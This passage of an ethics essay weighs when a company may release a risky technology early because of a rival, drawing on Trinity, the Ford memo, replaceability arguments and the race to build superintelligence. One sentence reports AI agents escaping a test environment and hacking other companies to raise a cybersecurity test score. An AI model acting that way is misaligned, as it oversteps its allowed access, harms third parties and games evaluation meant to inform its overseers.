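All these tests need probabilities, which may be little better than guesses for a new technology. Suppose again that estimates among Company A's staff run from 0.1% to 5%, and that three months' work would remove three-quarters of the risk, whatever its size. The break-even point is a risk of 0.8%, at which the delay prevents 6 expected deaths and leads to 6 others. A director who believes the risk is 0.1% will want to release now, and one who believes it is 2% will want to wait, even if they agree completely about ethics.

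Expected-loss calculations become harder to rely on as the possible loss grows. If a disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of it means 8 expected deaths, so Hand's formula would require a delay that removed this risk even if the delay caused 6 deaths. Yet nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk in an untested technology, and an opponent of any project can imagine some way for it to end the world. It would be foolish to let every such possibility stop a project, and equally foolish to ignore a possible catastrophe just because nobody can measure its probability. A responsible organisation can instead find out whether the danger is real.

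The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced a problem of this kind. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion, and that this might spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe quickly found reasons to doubt it. Teller and others later calculated that the burning air would lose heat faster than the reaction produced it, so the reaction would die out. William Saunders writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the calculations had put the matter beyond reasonable doubt before the first test explosion, Trinity, in July 1945.

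The project's scientists and the officials in charge of them made this judgement in secret. As Saunders notes, Congress was mostly unaware of the project's existence and purpose, and the rest of the world had no say.

We know less about what chance of disaster they would have tolerated. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in the 1950s that he would have stopped if the chance had come out above about three in a million. Bethe rejected this story and insisted that ignition was impossible, not just improbable. If Compton did have such a limit, it was less cautious than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Compton had feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany had surrendered by the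 time of the test.

Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years on aligning advanced AI, says he could accept the Trinity test given the evidence the physicists had. He isn't sure how much risk would have been too much, but thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone probably would have been. That would have meant 2.3 million expected deaths.

A calculation can also be wrong, and when the calculated risk is very small, the chance of a mistake may matter more than the result. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but one in 1,000 calculations of this kind contains a serious mistake, and when there is a mistake the true chance is 1%. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. Expert bomb designers made a serious mistake when they overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients of the Castle Bravo bomb, which exploded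 in 1954 with about two and a half times the predicted force.

Saunders therefore wants a large margin for error. He says that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify a risk to others, but that benefits 10 times as large might, if the people making the estimate are confident that it isn't off by a factor of ten. Over five years, releasing Company A's product now would save 6 people for each expected death, which is below his margin. Releasing it after three months would save about 23, which is well above it.

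He also ranks kinds of evidence, with a solid theory that allows precise estimates near the top and a feeling that the system is probably fine at the bottom. He thinks the physicists had such a theory and that AI developers probably can't get one. The developers have to rely on tests, and a test that fails to find a danger is much weaker evidence than a calculation showing that the danger can't exist. He especially criticises developers who patch dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, since they can't know how many similar problems remain.

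### Whether doing the sum shows indifference

Many people find it repellent for a company to weigh deaths against money. The standard example is an internal Ford memo that the magazine Mother Jones published in 1977. The memo estimated the costs and benefits of a change to prevent fuel leaks, and *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (Mother Jones, 1977) gives its figures.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
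|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million cars and light trucks | $11 | **$137 million** |

Ford prepared the memo in 1973 to argue against a proposed federal safety standard. It dealt with fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, and covered all manufacturers' cars and light trucks in the United States. The memo is famous as the document in which Ford decided to let people burn in its Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. But it wasn't about the Pinto, which had already been on sale for more than two years, or about rear-end collisions, and it didn't estimate what Ford would have to pay in lawsuits.

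That does not clear Ford of blame for the Pinto. The law professor Gary Schwartz, who reviewed the record of the best-known Pinto trial, thought it plausible that Ford had rejected about $9 worth of safety improvements per car mainly because of their cost, knowing that more customers would die. Critics should rely on that evidence rather than the memo.

The memo's main weakness is the low value it puts on a life. Viscusi says that Ford took the $200,000 from typical court awards, though other accounts trace it to the federal safety regulator. Court awards mainly replace the family's lost income, so they leave out most of what people would pay to stay alive. Using the memo's other figures, the change would have been worth making if a life was worth more than about $690,000. The Department of Transportation later valued a life at $9.1 million, or about $1.7 million in 1973 dollars, and at that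 value Ford's own method would have supported the safety standard.

Viscusi has tested whether jurors punish companies just for weighing the cost of a safety measure against its benefits. He gave 489 people who were eligible for jury service a story about a car with a dangerous electrical system. The company had not made a design change that would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the design. Participants were asked whether they would also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish, and how much. Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done beforehand. A follow-up with 206 people tested two more versions.

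| What the company had done | Share awarding punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, from court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which played no part in the decision (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
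| Analysis, with an explanation that similar studies had led to other safety improvements (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

The change would have cost $4 million for each life saved. A company that valued a life at the regulator's figure of $3 million was therefore following the government's method when it decided against the change, yet jurors gave it the heaviest punishment. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million acted as an anchor and jurors felt they had to name a larger sum to make an impression on the company.

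The survey respondents answered alone, and members of a real jury might talk each other out of some of this reaction. MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result should not surprise anyone after the controversy over the Pinto. Some of the reaction is also defensible, because a company that has studied a danger is plainly aware of it, and awareness matters to recklessness. In a case about fires in General Motors trucks, jurors who had seen the company's risk analysis kept telling an interviewer that "they knew". But awareness can't explain why the median award almost tripled when the company valued its victims' lives more highly.

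Whether a company weighs the costs and benefits of safety is a poor test of indifference, because a company that cares nothing for its victims can skip the calculation. Viscusi thinks that verdicts like these taught American carmakers to stop analysing risks. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches, which by the company's own count had killed at least 13 people. According to Viscusi, the 315-page report of an internal investigation mentioned no study weighing the safety of the switch. It did describe the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should happen and knew that nothing would. Valuing 13 lives at $9.1 million each gives $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost of the recall, so even a crude calculation would have favoured a recall.

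What a company puts into its calculation is much better evidence of indifference. If Company A counts the 1,000 deaths only as lawsuits, or leaves out bystanders because they aren't customers, it gives those people too little weight. The same is true if it does the calculation after choosing the launch date.

Outsiders can also misjudge the release. After a disaster, they will struggle to imagine how the decision looked when the harm was only a risk. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, state judges did better than people eligible for jury service, who made especially large errors about unlikely accidents with very large losses, the kind of risk Company A is taking.

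### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Suppose a stranger takes your savings without asking, places them on a bet with excellent odds, and wins. He may have done you a favour, but he had no right to make the bet. Likewise, a company that exposes a whole population to a small chance of catastrophe may have weighed the danger against the benefits correctly and still lack the authority to make that decision for them.

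Airlines and drug companies impose risks on people, but they do so under public oversight. An airline doesn't need permission from everyone whose house it flies over, but it must follow rules made by a public authority, and the people underneath can try to change those rules. A drug company needs a regulator's approval however good its trial results are. When a technology is too new to have a regulator, releasing it may be legal, but only because nobody has yet decided on the public's behalf whether to allow it.

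Saunders thinks an organisation should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority it can get. For a risk to the whole world, that authority would ideally include people outside the organisation's own country. At least some of those deciding should have no conflict of interest. He would not trust people who have spent years building a system to think critically about its dangers, even if they have worked hard to make it safe.

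Saunders says he began to form these principles while OpenAI was discussing rules for AI systems that might endanger humanity as a whole. The first draft of the rules didn't say whether OpenAI would release such a system, and a senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and others objected, and he credits OpenAI with then promising not to release systems in the two most dangerous categories unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive still had the main say over whether a system was safe enough, and could overrule the company's safety advisers.

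Refusing to release is also a decision made for everyone, including patients who die during the delay without having consented to it. A company therefore can't treat waiting as automatically innocent. But waiting leaves most options open, including releasing next month, whereas a catastrophe can't be undone. The company also didn't cause the disease that is killing the patients, but its product would cause the residents' deaths.

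There may be nobody suitable to ask, because no world body can license a risk to humanity, and a government may be ignorant, slow or controlled by the company. The company can still publish its estimate, let independent experts criticize it, and give the people at risk a chance to object before the decision is final. These steps don't amount to consent, but they are much better than a private vote of the board. If Company A waited three months and then released the technology without taking any of these steps, it would have a good answer to the charge that the risk was too high. It would still have wronged the residents by deciding for them, though less seriously than if it had asked them, heard them refuse, and released it anyway.

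## Testing the claim that someone else would do it anyway

If Company A had no rival, it should wait three months, so its case for releasing now depends on the rival. It argues that if it waits, the rival will release first, and that the rival's version carries a 4% chance of the same disaster.

If this argument works, the release is justified and the company needs no excuse.

### Making no difference and keeping out someone worse

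The replaceability argument usually has two premises.

1. If we don't release this product, someone else will release one that is at least as dangerous.
2. It is permissible to expose people to a danger if they would otherwise face one at least as great.

It follows that we may release the product.

A rival's product that is "at least as" dangerous as ours may be equally dangerous or worse. We can claim that our release makes people safer only if the rival's product is worse. Otherwise, we can claim only that our release makes no difference, which is a much weaker defense.

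Bernard Williams's story of Jim helps to separate the two claims. A soldier who is about to shoot twenty villagers offers to spare nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Many people who reject consequentialism still think that Jim may do it, partly because that villager will die anyway. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses a variation by the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which the soldier plans to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans for doing it instead. Accepting would leave nobody worse off, but it would surely be wrong. The second premise permits it, so that premise is false as it stands.

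A company that releases a product as dangerous as its rival's, and takes the revenue the rival would have earned, seems similar to Jim in the jellybeans case. One difference is that Jim has to kill the villager to get his reward, whereas the company makes money whether or not the disaster happens. Christensen makes the same point about arms dealers, who keep their profits even if rebels blow up the weapons on delivery. But he suggests that these dealers still exploit their victims. They profit by contributing to other people's misfortune, whereas a funeral director profits by making it easier to bear.

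So "it makes no difference" is not enough, and Company A needs the stronger claim that its release protects people from something worse.

### Small shares and spirals

Even the weaker claim is often false. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover accepted that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference, but thought many acts only seem to make none.

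In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say that he harmed no one, but the villagers go hungry. Glover answers that each bandit took a hundred beans, which is one person's lunch.

The same reasoning applies to developers who each add a little to a shared danger, for example by making it slightly easier to design a weapon. Each is responsible for a share of the harm, even if no single release makes a noticeable difference. The reasoning doesn't apply if one product replaces another, so a company that argues someone else would release the technology anyway has to show that its product will replace the rival's rather than add to it.

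Glover also described spirals, such as when a political party loses votes, starts to look like a lost cause, and so loses more. Releases can spiral too. If Company A brings its launch forward, the rival may cut testing to keep up, and a third company may then do the same. Company A's release might therefore look harmless compared with the product it displaced, but still make the next three products more dangerous.

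### When the replacement would be worse

Williams's other famous example is George, a chemist in poor health with a family to support. A laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. George opposes such weapons, but he learns that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will develop them zealously. Williams thought consequentialists were too quick to tell George to take the job, because they ignored his integrity, his loyalty to the commitments that make him who he is.

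In *The moral problem of worse actors*, Wisor (2014) doubts that integrity requires George to refuse the job. George is also committed to his family, and presumably to there being fewer weapons in the world. If he refused and his replacement built something that killed hundreds of millions of people, we would hesitate to hold George up as a model of integrity.

But Wisor doesn't think George should look only at the outcome. He imagines a commander with orders to massacre 1,000 innocent people. If the commander refuses, his deputy will kill the same 1,000 and also break someone's finger. It is absurd to say the commander must lead the massacre to save the finger. Wisor concludes that the case for doing something bad in place of a worse actor gets stronger as the gap between the two outcomes grows, and that some acts are so bad that nobody is ever obliged to do them. Even when taking the worse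 actor's place is permissible, he thinks it remains objectionable and creates further duties.

One objection is that people should care most about avoiding wrongdoing themselves. Solzhenitsyn wrote that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, is sceptical of this attitude because he thinks that preventing wrongdoing is everybody's business, whoever the wrongdoer is. He does accept a practical reason to concentrate on our own conduct, which is that we can usually control it much better than other people's. Company A can be certain that it won't release its own product next week, but it can only guess what its rival will do.

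Sometimes a worse actor does take the place of one that withdraws. Around 2000, the Canadian company Talisman owned part of an oil venture in Sudan, where the government was using oil money to fight a civil war. Human rights campaigners pressed Talisman to leave, and it sold its stake to an Indian state company that was less open to such pressure. Wisor thinks the sale may have left the Sudanese worse off.

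Unlike the developers of most new technologies, Talisman could keep the other company out by holding on to its oil stake. Wisor limits his argument to cases like this, in which only one party can carry out the activity at a time. He excludes arms sales to a war zone if every sale adds to the number of weapons there. Many software products are closer to the arms sales, because the rival can release its version the day after Company A releases its own.

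MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, also relies on a limited number of places. He imagines a graduate called Sophie. If she would save ten lives a week in a charity job, and the next applicant would save nine, then by taking the job she saves only one more. He applies the same subtraction to harm. If Sophie turns down a job as a petrochemical engineer, somebody else will take it, and the company will probably emit about as much carbon dioxide as before. She could take the job and give much of her salary away, and even the people she is supposedly harming might end up better off. (He doesn't extend the argument to hit men.)

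The argument that someone else would do it anyway is reasonable for an engineer who is one of fifty applicants for a single post, but much weaker for a leading company. Companies don't compete for a fixed number of releases, and competitors watch what a market leader does in a way that nobody watches a job applicant. An engineer might therefore be replaceable even if her company is not.

### What the company would have to know

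In 2014, Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought the gas from the United States.

Christensen shows that a seller must know a lot before it can claim that someone else would make the sale anyway. It must know that other suppliers could provide the same quantity at the same time, and that their governments would let them. The price matters too, because a regime that gets its weapons cheaply can spend the savings on more weapons. In 2015 Britain licensed a firm to sell Hong Kong unlimited amounts of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. Because the government set no limit, it didn't know how much the firm would sell, so it could hardly know that the sales would make no difference.

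The seller also needs this evidence before the sale. Suppose an official approves a sale without checking, and it later turns out that another country would have supplied the same weapons. Christensen thinks the official still seems to have acted wrongly, because anyone who arms a brutal regime should presume that the sale will make a difference until the evidence suggests otherwise. If Company A releases its product without looking into the rival's plans, it can't justify the decision later by pointing out that the rival was nearly ready.

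Critics can't demand certainty about what a competitor will do, since nobody ever has it. Wisor proposes giving the worse actor less weight as its arrival becomes less likely, which is easy to do with Company A's figures.

### Company A's decision to release

Leave aside the lives that the product would save, and suppose that whichever company releases first takes the whole market. If Company A releases now, the risk of disaster is 2%. If it waits, there is some probability, r, that the rival gets in first with its 4% product. Otherwise Company A releases its improved product, with a risk of 0.5%. The total risk of waiting, in percentage points, is

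0.5 × (1 − r) + 4 × r = 0.5 + 3.5r.

This equals 2 when r is about 43%. Releasing now lowers the total risk only if the rival's chance of winning during the three months is higher than that. A rival being "close behind" or one that "might" release first isn't enough. If the chance is 25%, waiting carries a risk of about 1.4% and is safer.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | How likely the rival's win must be before releasing now is safer |
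|---|---|
| Original figures | More than 43% |
| The rival's product has a 2.5% risk, not 4% | More than 75% |
| The company that loses the race has a 25% chance of releasing anyway if it is the rival | More than 60% |
| The same, with a 50% chance | Releasing now is never safer |
| Company A shares its safety work, which cuts the rival's risk to 2% | Releasing now is never safer |

In the third and fourth rows, the two products' risks add together. If the rival has an even chance of releasing after Company A does, an early release mostly exposes the public to a second danger on top of the first. The last row shows that the company has options besides releasing and waiting. It could help the rival make its product safer, though few companies would want to.

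There is also reason to doubt the 4% figure. Company A knows less about the rival's product than about its own, and it has a motive to overestimate the rival's risk. The rival may reason the same way about Company A. Suppose each company believes that its own product has a 2% risk and the other's has 4%. At least one of them must be wrong about whose product is safer, but each may conclude that it protects the public by rushing, and both then give up the work that would have cut the risk to 0.5%.

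Barely passing the threshold is a weak justification. If r is 45%, releasing now prevents less than one expected death among the 1,000 people at risk, and a small error in any of the estimates would reverse the result. Saunders's demand for a large margin seems as sensible here as it did when the company was weighing benefits.

The calculation also assumes that both products threaten the same people. If the rival's product would endanger a different town, Company A would be protecting that town by endangering its own neighbours, who would have been safe if it had waited and lost. MacAskill's argument works best if everyone who seems to be harmed actually benefits. Christensen similarly notes that many people who would let Jim shoot one of the twenty villagers would not let him save the twenty by killing someone from the next village.

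### The decision to enter the race

Before Company A starts work, the rival is alone and will release a product with a 4% risk if nobody interferes. Company A's founders think they could build one with a 2% risk, and they give themselves a 20% chance of finishing first. It seems that entering can only make the public safer.

If the rival carries on as before, the founders are right that competing lowers the total risk, which falls from 4% to 3.6% (a 20% chance of a 2% risk and an 80% chance of a 4% risk). But a company with a new competitor may hurry. If the competition adds x percentage points to the rival's risk, the total becomes (3.6 + 0.8x)%. If x is more than 0.5, the total is above 4% and the founders have made things worse.

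Staying out might also preserve a chance of regulation. Suppose that with only one developer there is a 10% chance that the government will impose rules that cut its risk to 0.5%, and that a race would eliminate that chance. The risk of staying out is then 3.65%, not 4%, and entering increases the overall risk if it adds more than about 0.06 percentage points to the rival's risk. If the chance of rules were 12%, entering would be the more dangerous choice even if the rival didn't hurry at all.

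Nobody can predict a competitor's reaction to within 0.06 points. Founders with an even chance of winning would have more room for error. If the chance of rules were still 10%, their entry would backfire only if it added more than 1.3 points to the rival's risk. But new entrants with a good cause tend to be optimistic about their chances and their influence, and either kind of optimism makes entering look better.

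By entering the race, a company can also create the reason for releasing first. If Company A's entry later makes its rival hurry, an early release may be safer, but Company A is then protecting people from a danger it helped to create.

### Building superintelligence because others will

AI developers who take extinction seriously depend on the replaceability argument more than most companies do. Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the dangers of AI, explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), shortly before he started work at Anthropic. He thinks the technology such companies are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He doesn't believe that better medicine or economic growth currently justifies anyone in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he thinks even someone who cared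 only about the near future would probably do better to wait a few years for safer methods. In his view, the only viable justification is that somebody else may build it anyway.

Carlsmith adds that this justification has bad versions, such as wanting to join in the excitement because it will happen anyway. Even the good version is unusual in that it would no longer apply if everybody stopped. He therefore supports coordinated, enforceable limits on all developers, and he thinks Anthropic might one day have to drop out on its own.

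Carlsmith also considers an argument that the companies should stop without waiting for limits. People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Some decision theorists think the case for racing fails if the two sides reason alike, because they will probably reach the same decision, so each should choose the policy it wants both to follow. Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will keep racing whatever anyone else does. Their decisions don't depend on the kind of reasoning that might lead Anthropic to stop, so Anthropic can't treat its own choice as a guide to theirs.

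This is a good reply for those developers, but it doesn't cover rivals who would like to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, said no single company could slow down because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

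If each of those companies is going ahead only because the others are, then none is certain to go ahead whatever happens, and the first premise of the replaceability argument is weaker than it looks. The companies lack a way to trust one another. A company can test this by publicly offering to stop if named rivals do the same. It damages its own case if it says that only common rules would let it slow down and then lobbies against them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the legislator Alex Bores made roughly this complaint about OpenAI, citing its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

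### The argument from defence

In the essay that warned about scaling at full speed, Pachocki also gave what he considers the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. The argument is that other people's AI will be dangerous, and defending against it will take powerful AI that does what its makers intend. His examples of defense include securing computer systems, stopping rogue AI agents as they act, and inventing new kinds of protection.

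This differs from the replaceability argument because it doesn't require Company A's product to keep the rival's off the market. Suppose the rival's product is already out and carries a 4% risk. Releasing Company A's product now would halve that risk but add 2% of its own, leaving the total at 4%. With three more months of work, Company A's product would add only 0.5%. If the rival's danger is spread evenly over two years, people would face 0.5 points of it without protection during the wait, and half of the remaining 3.5 points afterwards. Adding Company A's own 0.5% brings the total to 2.75%. Even in an emergency, the defender can do better by waiting to make its product safer, unless most of the danger lies in the next few weeks.

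The argument is also a better justification for building a technology than for releasing it generally. In April 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Such a model can help maintainers repair the affected software, but it can also help attackers break in, so a company whose real aim is defence has a strong reason to give defenders access first.

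Defensive work can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. If competitors copy or steal a defensive model, defenders then have to protect against that model too. Pachocki is right that defence is needed, and he warns that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness".

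### "The Chinese won't pause"

Governments make the replaceability argument too. In September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

Bessent's argument has a gap when a company uses it. If one American developer delays its product by three months, the new leader will probably be another American developer. The company has to show that its own delay would put China ahead, which is much harder than showing that a long pause by the whole country would.

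The prediction about China is also open to doubt. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) called the story of a race between the two countries misleading, because China was prioritizing long-term development over superintelligence. Two months after his remark, Bessent said that the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is far short of a pause, but it is some evidence that China will cooperate on safety. President Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, so a Chinese minister could have argued that China can't pause because the Americans won't.

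Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that at least matches the best humans at every kind of mental work. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, then revise them twice. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and higher is better.

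| | Neither races | One side races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| After counting the risk of catastrophe | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| After doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. The second lowers the value of a race because haste makes several catastrophes more likely, including war and loss of control over the AI. Safety researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of models if development goes twice as fast. The third row lowers the value of racing alone, since a country that falls behind may still steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

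These changes weaken the case for racing but don't defeat it. In the last row, a country does no worse by racing than by holding back if the other side holds back, and does better by racing if the other side races. If each side's decision had no effect on the other's, racing would still look like the safer choice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument therefore depends on their further claim that the two countries' decisions affect each other. A country that races gives its opponent a reason to race, and a country that holds back can offer cooperation. Suppose that the numbers are real quantities and that China will certainly race if America does. America then gets 1 by racing. If America holds back, it gets 3 if China also holds back and 0 if China races, so holding back is better if the chance that China will follow is more than one in three.

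They don't say what a country should do if its opponent will race whatever happens, because they think no real opponent is like that. Bessent would presumably disagree. But they suggest that human extinction might be worse than domination by a rival. If so, a country might do better to lose the race than to join it, and Bessent is wrong to say that nothing else matters.

They also warn that the argument for racing can be self-fulfilling. When they wrote, they saw no AGI race between governments. Either government could start one by announcing that the other will never stop. The other side would hear this, conclude that restraint is pointless, and speed up, which would make the original prediction look like good judgement. The same can happen between companies. If Company A tells everyone that its rival is about to launch, and hurries to beat it, the rival's chance of launching within three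 months may rise from 25% to 60%. Company A's calculation would then favour an early release, but only because the company had acted as if it already did.

### When the rival drops out

Christensen distinguishes between two kinds of arms exporter. A conditional exporter sells weapons to a brutal regime only if it expects the sale to make no difference. An unconditional exporter would sell them anyway and mentions the competition because it sounds better. Both can offer the same defence, and they are hard to tell apart until the competition goes away.

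The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced that situation at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. Rotblat, a Pole who had lost his wife in the German occupation, hated the idea of using science to build such a weapon. But he worked on it because he feared that Hitler would get one first, and he thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Near the end of 1944, he learned that the Germans had given up their attempt and asked to leave. He was on his way back to Britain by Christmas.

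Rotblat's reason for building the bomb was that Germany might build one, so when that danger passed he had no reason left. Hardly anyone else drew the same conclusion. He later recalled that some of his colleagues wanted to find out whether the bomb would work before they argued about its use, and that others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Saving those lives may have been a good reason to continue, but the scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany needed to ask whether this different reason would have persuaded them to start.

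Suppose that, two weeks before Company A's launch, the rival announces that a failed safety test will delay its product by at least six months. Its chance of winning in the next three months falls to almost nothing. Waiting now carries a risk of about 0.5%, compared with 2% for releasing on schedule. A company that was hurrying only because of the rival would postpone the launch. If Company A keeps its launch date and now justifies it by citing patients who can't wait, the rival was probably never its main reason for hurrying.

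## Deciding whether competitive pressure excuses

Pressure from a rival can be a company's real reason for releasing a dangerous product without justifying the release. The company may still ask for less blame, because few others would have withstood that pressure.

This plea is easiest to test when nothing else supports the release. Suppose Company A's rival has a safer product, with a 0.5% risk of the disaster, and will launch it in a month. If Company A waits, the rival will take the whole market and Company A will go bankrupt. If Company A releases now, it will take the market, but with a 2% risk of the disaster. Compared with waiting, releasing now adds 15 expected deaths and saves 2 patients who would otherwise have waited a month. The release is plainly wrong, and the company's only reason for it is to survive.

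### Duress

A manager who ships a defective product because someone is holding her family hostage has the excuse that criminal lawyers call duress. The details vary between countries, but duress generally requires a serious threat, no reasonable way out, and some proportion between the harm threatened and the harm done. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the threat must be of unlawful force against a person, and "a person of reasonable firmness" must have been unable to resist it. English courts require a threat of death or serious injury, and they refuse the defence to anyone who could have escaped or gone to the police. In 1987 the House of Lords held that duress does not excuse murdering an innocent person, even when your own life is threatened.

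Company A would have no such defence in court. Nobody has threatened it with violence, and its rival is doing nothing unlawful by launching a better product. Contract law recognises economic duress, so a firm can sometimes escape an agreement it signed under illegitimate financial pressure. Ordinary commercial pressure is not enough, though, and even a successful claim only releases the firm from the agreement, without permitting it to endanger a third party.

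Moral judgement can be more flexible, since a threat to someone's livelihood may excuse some wrongs. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, accept that a worker told "Do X or else you're fired" may be acting under duress. But they distinguish this from the pressure of a competitive market, which is a general insecurity rather than an immediate threat.

That difference makes it harder to show that there was no alternative. A hostage-taker may give his victim five minutes, whereas a company falling behind usually has months to raise money, find a partner or sell itself. Silver and Garofalo quote Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, which had lent too much to property developers before the 2008 crash. He told an Irish parliamentary inquiry that if the bank had stopped lending, its competitors would have met its customers "with glee".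 But by his own account, stopping was an alternative that would have damaged the bank less than the crash did, though he said nobody there had the insight to see it.

Proportion is a bigger obstacle for Company A. Suppose a gangster threatens to burn down its headquarters tonight, when nobody is inside, unless it releases the product today. The building is uninsured, losing it would bankrupt the company, and the police can't come in time. This threat is immediate and criminal. We would probably blame the company less for giving in than for releasing early to suit a launch party, but the people living nearby would hardly think it had much of an excuse. A rival's launch threatens the company with the same loss, but lawfully, so it can't be a better excuse.

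The directors may reply that bankruptcy hurts people too. If 300 employees lose their jobs, some may also lose their homes, and that is a good reason to give the competitive pressure some weight. But most of the employees can find other work, and the investors chose to risk their money, while the 1,000 people at risk had no such choice.

### Two gunmen in a lift

A company under pressure may also complain that its rivals are breaking the rules. In *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983), Kavka builds an argument on this complaint. He imagines two distrustful rivals in a stalled lift, each pointing a loaded gun at the other. Pointing a gun at someone is normally wrong, but each man may keep his gun up because the other does.

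Kavka sees much of morality as a system of mutual restraint. You give up lying and stealing, and in return you get some protection from other people's lies and thefts. If others break the rules, you may have to break them too to avoid losing out. Kavka calls this a defensive violation. An offensive violation, which aims to gain an advantage over people who are keeping the rules, is still wrong.

One of Kavka's examples comes from an American executive's description of Italian corporate tax. Companies reported 30% to 70% less than their true profits, and officials treated the reported figure as an opening bid. The manager of an American bank's Italian subsidiary reported its profits honestly, and the subsidiary ended up paying more than its fair share. Kavka admires the manager's honesty but says that morality did not require it.

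Kavka allows defensive violations only when no authority effectively enforces the rule and the company is vulnerable to destruction. The vital interests of its owners or employees must also depend on its survival, because he thinks a corporation has no significant right to survive for its own sake. What the company stands to lose must outweigh the harm to innocent bystanders and the unfairness to competitors who still follow the rules.

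The last limit matters most for a dangerous product. In the original lift, each gunman endangers only the other. Kavka then fills the lift with children who could die in a shootout, and says it becomes highly debatable whether the men may keep their guns up. Company A's neighbours are like the children. They have not broken any rule that would make it fair to endanger them, and they were never competing with anybody.

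Kavka was mainly offering a justification, but a footnote extends his argument to excuses. If someone has a great deal at stake, and the harm to others only barely outweighs it, Kavka thinks it may be appropriate to excuse him or reduce his punishment. This could give Company A an excuse for releasing early against its original, more dangerous rival, if that rival's chance of winning was just below the 43% at which an early release becomes the safer choice. At 40%, leaving aside the patients, releasing early added only about one expected death, and a board that feared ruin would have some excuse for it. The footnote doesn't apply when the rival's product is safer, because 15 expected deaths more than barely outweigh the loss of a company.

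### "Everyone's doing it"

In *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, Ronald Green (1991) proposes five conditions for deciding when other people's bad behaviour justifies joining in. These conditions give very different results for Kavka's Italian companies and for Company A against its original rival.

| Condition, in outline | Italian companies | Company A |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back would unavoidably do us serious harm | Met, because honest firms overpay | Met if losing the race means closing |
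| Joining in stays within limits on harm to others | Met, because officials already allow for false figures | Not met, because 1,000 people face a 2% chance of death |
| Joining in doesn't encourage others | Met, because nearly everyone already does it | Doubtful, because competitors watch a leading company |
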